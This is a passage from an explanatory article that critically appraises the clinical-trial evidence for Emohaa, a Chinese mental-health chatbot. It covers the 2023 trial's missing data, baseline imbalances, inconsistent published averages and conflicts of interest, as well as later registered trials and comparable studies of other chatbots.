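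Huang told Tsinghua University that free conversation might help people process their emotions and so relieve distress for longer. He thought it was at least worth pursuing as part of wider support. The university also reported that anxiety returned more slowly in people who had used ES-Bot, but the later journal analysis found no such difference (p = 0.693). Sabour and colleagues say in the journal article that the follow-up had too few people to conclude that ES-Bot is better than CBT-Bot.

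### How much people used Emohaa and what they thought of it

Participants had an average of seven conversation sessions, with a range of 4 to 18. The team had asked them to talk to ES-Bot every day, which would have meant 21 sessions. Nobody reached that number despite the regular checks, and the average was a third of it. Sessions ranged from 5 to 87 turns. The paper does not report how many CBT-Bot exercises people completed, which would matter at least as much, since both groups had to do them.

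The word for "work" appeared in 20% of conversations, compared with 33% for "feeling", 11% for "mood" and 9.2% for "friends". The paper also lists "pressure" at 10.5%, although the Chinese word printed beside it, 学习, means "study". The problems people most wanted to discuss included their working environment, pressure at work, trouble concentrating and the loss of free time. They were also interested in meditation and going to bed earlier. The problems were mostly everyday ones, as one would expect from working adults who were not in therapy.

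The 69 Emohaa users who finished the trial also completed a satisfaction survey. Sixty had never had psychological counselling, and only two had ever taken psychiatric medication. The users rated CBT-Bot on a ten-point scale, and the team counted scores of 7 or more as moderate to high satisfaction. Fifty-six users gave scores in that range for how it worked, 47 for the exercises and 43 for the interface. Forty-nine (71%) would recommend it to others.

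Of the 31 people who rated ES-Bot, 24 considered it a suitable partner for a chat, 20 considered it a suitable outlet for their emotions, and 18 said that talking to it made them feel heard. Nineteen (61%) would recommend it. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the bots (p = 0.250). People who disliked Emohaa may well have been among the 73 users who dropped out, so the percentages probably overstate satisfaction with both bots.

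### The authors' conclusion

Sabour and colleagues conclude that Emohaa is "a practical and effective tool for reducing mental distress", specifically depression, negative affect and insomnia. They think ES-Bot might add a longer-term benefit for insomnia, which they see as a sign that chatbots that write their own replies have potential. They say the trial was too small and too short for its results to generalize to the public, and they plan larger and longer studies.

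## How far the evidence goes, and what later trials add

The 2023 trial gives some reason to think that Emohaa reduces depression and unpleasant emotions in people with mild symptoms. The authors call Emohaa an "effective tool", which goes further than the data support, because nearly half the participants supplied no final scores and some of the published averages conflict with one another. Two later trials compare Emohaa with human-led therapy, but no results from either appear to have been published.

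### Missing scores

The main analysis covered 247 people, but 113 of them (46%) had no final data. The team had excluded others after random assignment, so only 45% of the 301 people assigned provided final data.

Sabour and colleagues filled in the missing data by assuming that people who dropped out had not changed, and they defend this as relatively conservative. It is conservative if those people had improved. If some left because they felt worse, the analysis misses their decline, and it would miss more of it in the Emohaa (Full) group, which had the most dropouts, than on the waiting list, which had the lowest dropout rate.

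Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the data were missing completely at random, meaning that dropping out had nothing to do with people's scores or other characteristics. The result was highly significant (p < 0.001), which is evidence against this, but they mistakenly interpret it as showing that the data were missing at random.

### An untreated comparison group

Participants knew whether they were using Emohaa or waiting, and every outcome was self-reported. People who did three weeks of daily exercises may have rated their mood more favorably because they expected to feel better. People on the waiting list may have been disappointed, and their worsening depression accounts for a large part of Emohaa's apparent advantage. The research team also contacted Emohaa users who fell behind, and this attention could have helped by itself.

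Sabour and colleagues do not address these problems, although they regret having no follow-up data from the waiting list. The comparison would have been fairer if the people on the waiting list had had something to do, such as reading a self-help book.

Reviews disagree about how much the type of comparison group matters. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), a meta-analysis of trials in adolescents and young adults that includes Emohaa's, found no significant benefit over active treatments, but a significantly larger benefit over waiting lists and information alone. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025), which also includes the Emohaa trial, found almost no difference in effect between trials with active and passive comparison groups.

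### Unequal starting scores

The waiting-list group began with less depression than either Emohaa group. Symptoms fluctuate, so a group that happens to score high or low at first will tend to move back toward its usual level later. This could account for some of the difference in how the groups changed.

Sabour and colleagues point out that the starting differences were not statistically significant, but a non-significant difference can still distort a small effect. The review *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* puts the starting gap in depression at 0.33 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and is about 5 points here). It treats anything above 0.25 as a large imbalance.

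CBT-Bot users' advantage over the waiting list on depression falls from 2.15 points to 0.50 when the groups are compared on final scores instead of changes, and the advantage for people who used both bots falls from 2.47 to 1.50. Adjusting final scores for starting scores would normally give a result in between, but the paper doesn't report this analysis. On insomnia, the Emohaa (Full) group, which used both bots, finished slightly worse than the waiting list, at 16.31 against 15.97.

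### Sample size, company involvement and registration

The team planned the trial to detect a large effect, but the effects they found were small. The trial had enough participants to detect the change in depression, but too few to rule out a modest benefit from adding ES-Bot. By a standard calculation, with about 70 people in each Emohaa group, the difference between the groups would have to be nearly half a standard deviation for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Sabour and colleagues accept that the sample was too small for general conclusions.

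Half of the authors worked for Lingxin, as disclosed in the paper, and the company stood to gain from a good result. A university psychologist did the statistics, which was a useful safeguard, but company employees helped design the study and collect the data.

The paper gives no trial registration number. Registration creates a public, dated record of the planned outcomes and analyses, so readers can check whether researchers changed them after seeing the results. Here, the analysis changed between the preprint and the journal article. In the preprint, Sabour and colleagues analyzed only the 134 people who completed the study and concluded that Emohaa reduced anxiety. In the journal article, they made the stricter analysis of 247 people their main one, and it no longer showed an effect on anxiety.

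The hypothesis also became more specific. In the preprint, it was an improvement in "symptoms of mental distress". The version in the article names every outcome except positive affect, the only one on which neither analysis found an effect. A registration would show which version was closer to the original plan.

Testing five outcomes also raises the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck, and the paper reports no correction for this. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.01. Depression (0.002) and negative affect (0.003) would pass, but insomnia (0.026) would not.

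The paper reports little about harm. The final survey repeated the question about suicidal thoughts and self-harm that the team had used to exclude people at the start, but the article does not report how many participants' final answers suggested a risk. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reviewed 21 studies, including Emohaa's, and found that few had monitored harmful events systematically.

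### Mild symptoms described as moderate

The article describes participants' depression, anxiety and insomnia at the start as moderate. The preprint, which covers only the completers, describes mild depression, mild anxiety and insomnia below the clinical threshold. The preprint's description also fits the whole sample better than the article's does.

The confusion probably comes from the trial's scoring, which starts each answer at 1 instead of 0 and so adds nine points to everyone's depression total. Subtracting nine from the average of 16.43 gives about 7.4, which is in the mild range of 5 to 9. Subtracting seven from the average anxiety score of 16.23 gives about 9.2, just below the moderate range, which starts at 10. The insomnia score converts to roughly 9.5, below the clinical threshold, but this conversion is less exact because the usual questionnaire has five possible answers per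 question and the trial's had four.

On the usual scale, average depression scores fell from 8.32 to 7.15 in the CBT-Bot group and from 7.64 to 6.15 in the Emohaa (Full) group, and rose from 6.67 to 7.65 on the waiting list. All three averages were in the mild range at the start and end. That range suits a product for everyday distress, but the results don't show how Emohaa affects people with moderate or severe depression. They might benefit more, since *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found larger effects in trials whose participants had more serious symptoms.

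### Averages that do not fit together

The preprint gives average scores for the completers, and the article gives them for all 247 participants. The article counts every dropout as unchanged, so the preprint's averages should predict the article's. On the waiting list, for example, anxiety among the 65 completers fell by 0.19 points, from 14.45 to 14.26. That is a fall of about 0.12 when averaged over all 105 people in the group, so the group's average should have gone from 15.83 to 15.71, but the article gives 14.45.

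The expected scores below are a new calculation from the two sets of averages and appear in neither version of the paper.

| Outcome and group | Starting score, everyone | Change among completers | Expected final score | Published final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, CBT-Bot | 16.72 | −3.60 | 14.82 | 14.69 |
| Anxiety, Emohaa (Full) | 16.34 | −3.32 | 14.87 | 14.12 |
| Anxiety, waiting list | 15.83 | −0.19 | 15.71 | 14.45 |
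| Negative affect, CBT-Bot | 23.33 | −5.74 | 20.30 | 21.07 |
| Negative affect, Emohaa (Full) | 22.98 | −3.25 | 21.54 | 20.81 |
| Negative affect, waiting list | 21.25 | +0.17 | 21.36 | 22.89 |

The largest mismatches are in the waiting-list group. Its published anxiety score is better than expected, which may be why the main analysis found no effect on anxiety, but its negative affect score is worse than expected, which increases Emohaa's apparent benefit. Positive affect scores in the Emohaa (Full) group don't match either. They rose by 3.29 points among completers, yet the article reports a fall of 2.01 for the whole group, which would be impossible if the other participants' scores had stayed the same.

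The two versions also imply that people who dropped out started with more anxiety than those who stayed, averaging about 17.5 compared with 15.2. A gap that size among 247 people would be highly significant, but both versions report no significant difference (p = 0.558).

Some participants supplied only partial data at the end, which might explain some of this. Copying errors are also possible, since the article has others. Besides the misplaced F value for anxiety, it gives the size of the insomnia effect among completers as 0.5%, where the preprint has 5%. The preprint can't be used to check the depression figures because its figures conflict with each other. Its table implies a starting average of 12.0, while its text gives 8.01, and the difference in scoring doesn't reconcile them. Only the raw data can settle these questions, and Sabour and colleagues say they will make the data available.

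### How reviewers rated the trial

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* used a standard Cochrane tool to rate each trial's risk of bias. It rated the Emohaa trial as having "some concerns" overall, the middle of three ratings. The concerns were about missing data, how outcomes were measured and how the reported results were selected. Nine of the 14 trials in the meta-analysis received the same overall rating, five were at high risk and none were at low risk.

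That seems lenient. The review rated the trial's randomization as low risk, although the paper does not explain how the team generated the random assignment and the review flags the imbalance in depression. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* was stricter, putting 25 of its 31 trials at high risk. Its main text does not rate Emohaa separately, but its common reasons for a high rating included uneven dropout and self-reports from people who believed in the treatment. Both apply at least partly to the Emohaa trial.

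### Two trials against human-led therapy

The Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing ran both later trials, which tested newer versions of Emohaa. Each compared Emohaa with both a waiting list and an established form of help.

The first trial (NCT06735807) planned to enroll 80 people aged 18 to 25 with at least moderate depression or anxiety. According to Syfrah, one group used Emohaa and another attended six weekly one-hour group sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for difficult thoughts and feelings while acting on what matters to them. The researchers predicted that Emohaa would reduce depression and anxiety more than the group therapy would.

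That is an ambitious prediction for a trial with about 27 people per group, which could reliably detect only a large difference. The researchers also listed eight primary outcomes, each measured repeatedly over ten weeks, so they had many chances to find a significant result. The trial started on September 20, 2024, but they did not submit the registration until December 6. By then, the first participants could have completed the ten-week schedule, so the registration is weak evidence that the researchers chose the outcomes before seeing any data.

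The second trial (NCT06992180) has a more informative design. It aimed to enroll 222 people aged 15 to 30, divided equally between Emohaa, individual counseling and a waiting list. ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes the counseling as six weekly sessions based on CBT, either in person or remote. Participants needed a depression score above 14 or an anxiety score above 12. If these scores are on the usual scales, they would have had considerably more severe symptoms than the average participant in the 2023 study. The primary outcomes were depression, anxiety, insomnia and academic burnout, and the follow-up lasted a month.

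Even so, finding no significant difference between Emohaa and counseling would not prove that they work equally well. To show that, researchers normally decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment could be and still count as comparable, and the record includes no such limit. With 74 people per group, the trial could easily miss a modest advantage for counselors.

A university sponsored both later trials, which makes them more independent of Lingxin than the first trial. The separation is incomplete, though, because the contacts for the second trial, Yi Feng and Wenzhi Wu, have worked with a Lingxin employee. They co-wrote *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* (Feng, Hang and colleagues, 2025) with Xiyao Xiao, who worked at Lingxin and had helped design the 2023 trial. This doesn't show that Lingxin had any role in the later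 trials.

The first trial finished in December 2024, and Tundra Space lists the second as completed in September 2025. As of December 2026, the results of both appear to be unpublished. Delays this long are common, but they matter because unfavorable results are often less likely to be published. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* found signs of this among chatbot trials, with clearly significant results about 3.5 times as likely to enter its analysis as weaker ones.

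### Evidence from other chatbots

Trials of other chatbots make Emohaa's effect on depression more plausible. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials and found a reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations, but no significant effect on anxiety across eight trials. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in young people, and it matches the main analysis of the Emohaa trial. However, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found that chatbots reduced anxiety.

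It is less clear whether generated replies help more than scripted ones. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, tested this with Woebot, an American CBT chatbot. They randomly assigned 160 adults to either a scripted version or one in which a language model generated some of the text. Users reported that the generative version described their problems accurately 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. After two weeks, however, the two groups were about equally satisfied and felt a similar bond with the chatbot.

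This resembles the Emohaa trial, in which adding ES-Bot had no detectable benefit over three weeks. But Campellone and colleagues, who all worked for Woebot's maker, did not report symptom scores, and their trial was too small to establish differences between the versions. Woebot's language model worked within a structured program and under strict filters, whereas ES-Bot held open conversations.

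Comparisons of generative and scripted chatbots across trials are inconclusive. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, generative chatbots had the largest effect on overall distress, but their effect on depression was too uncertain to be significant. Only three of the trials used generative chatbots, and one of these was Emohaa's, which the review also counts as scripted. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, note that few studies compare the two types directly.

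A newer question is whether people need a specialized product like Emohaa when general-purpose chatbots are available. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults to Nancy, ChatGPT, an e-book or a waiting list for 28 days. They registered the trial and adjusted for starting scores. Nancy reduced depression by 2.13 points more than ChatGPT, 2.95 points more than the waiting list and 5.81 points more than the e-book. These figures imply that e-book readers did worse than people on the waiting list, a strange result that makes the e-book a poor comparison. The advantage over ChatGPT is better evidence that specialized training can help, but it was measured only for Nancy's model, and neither of the later Emohaa trials included a general-purpose chatbot.
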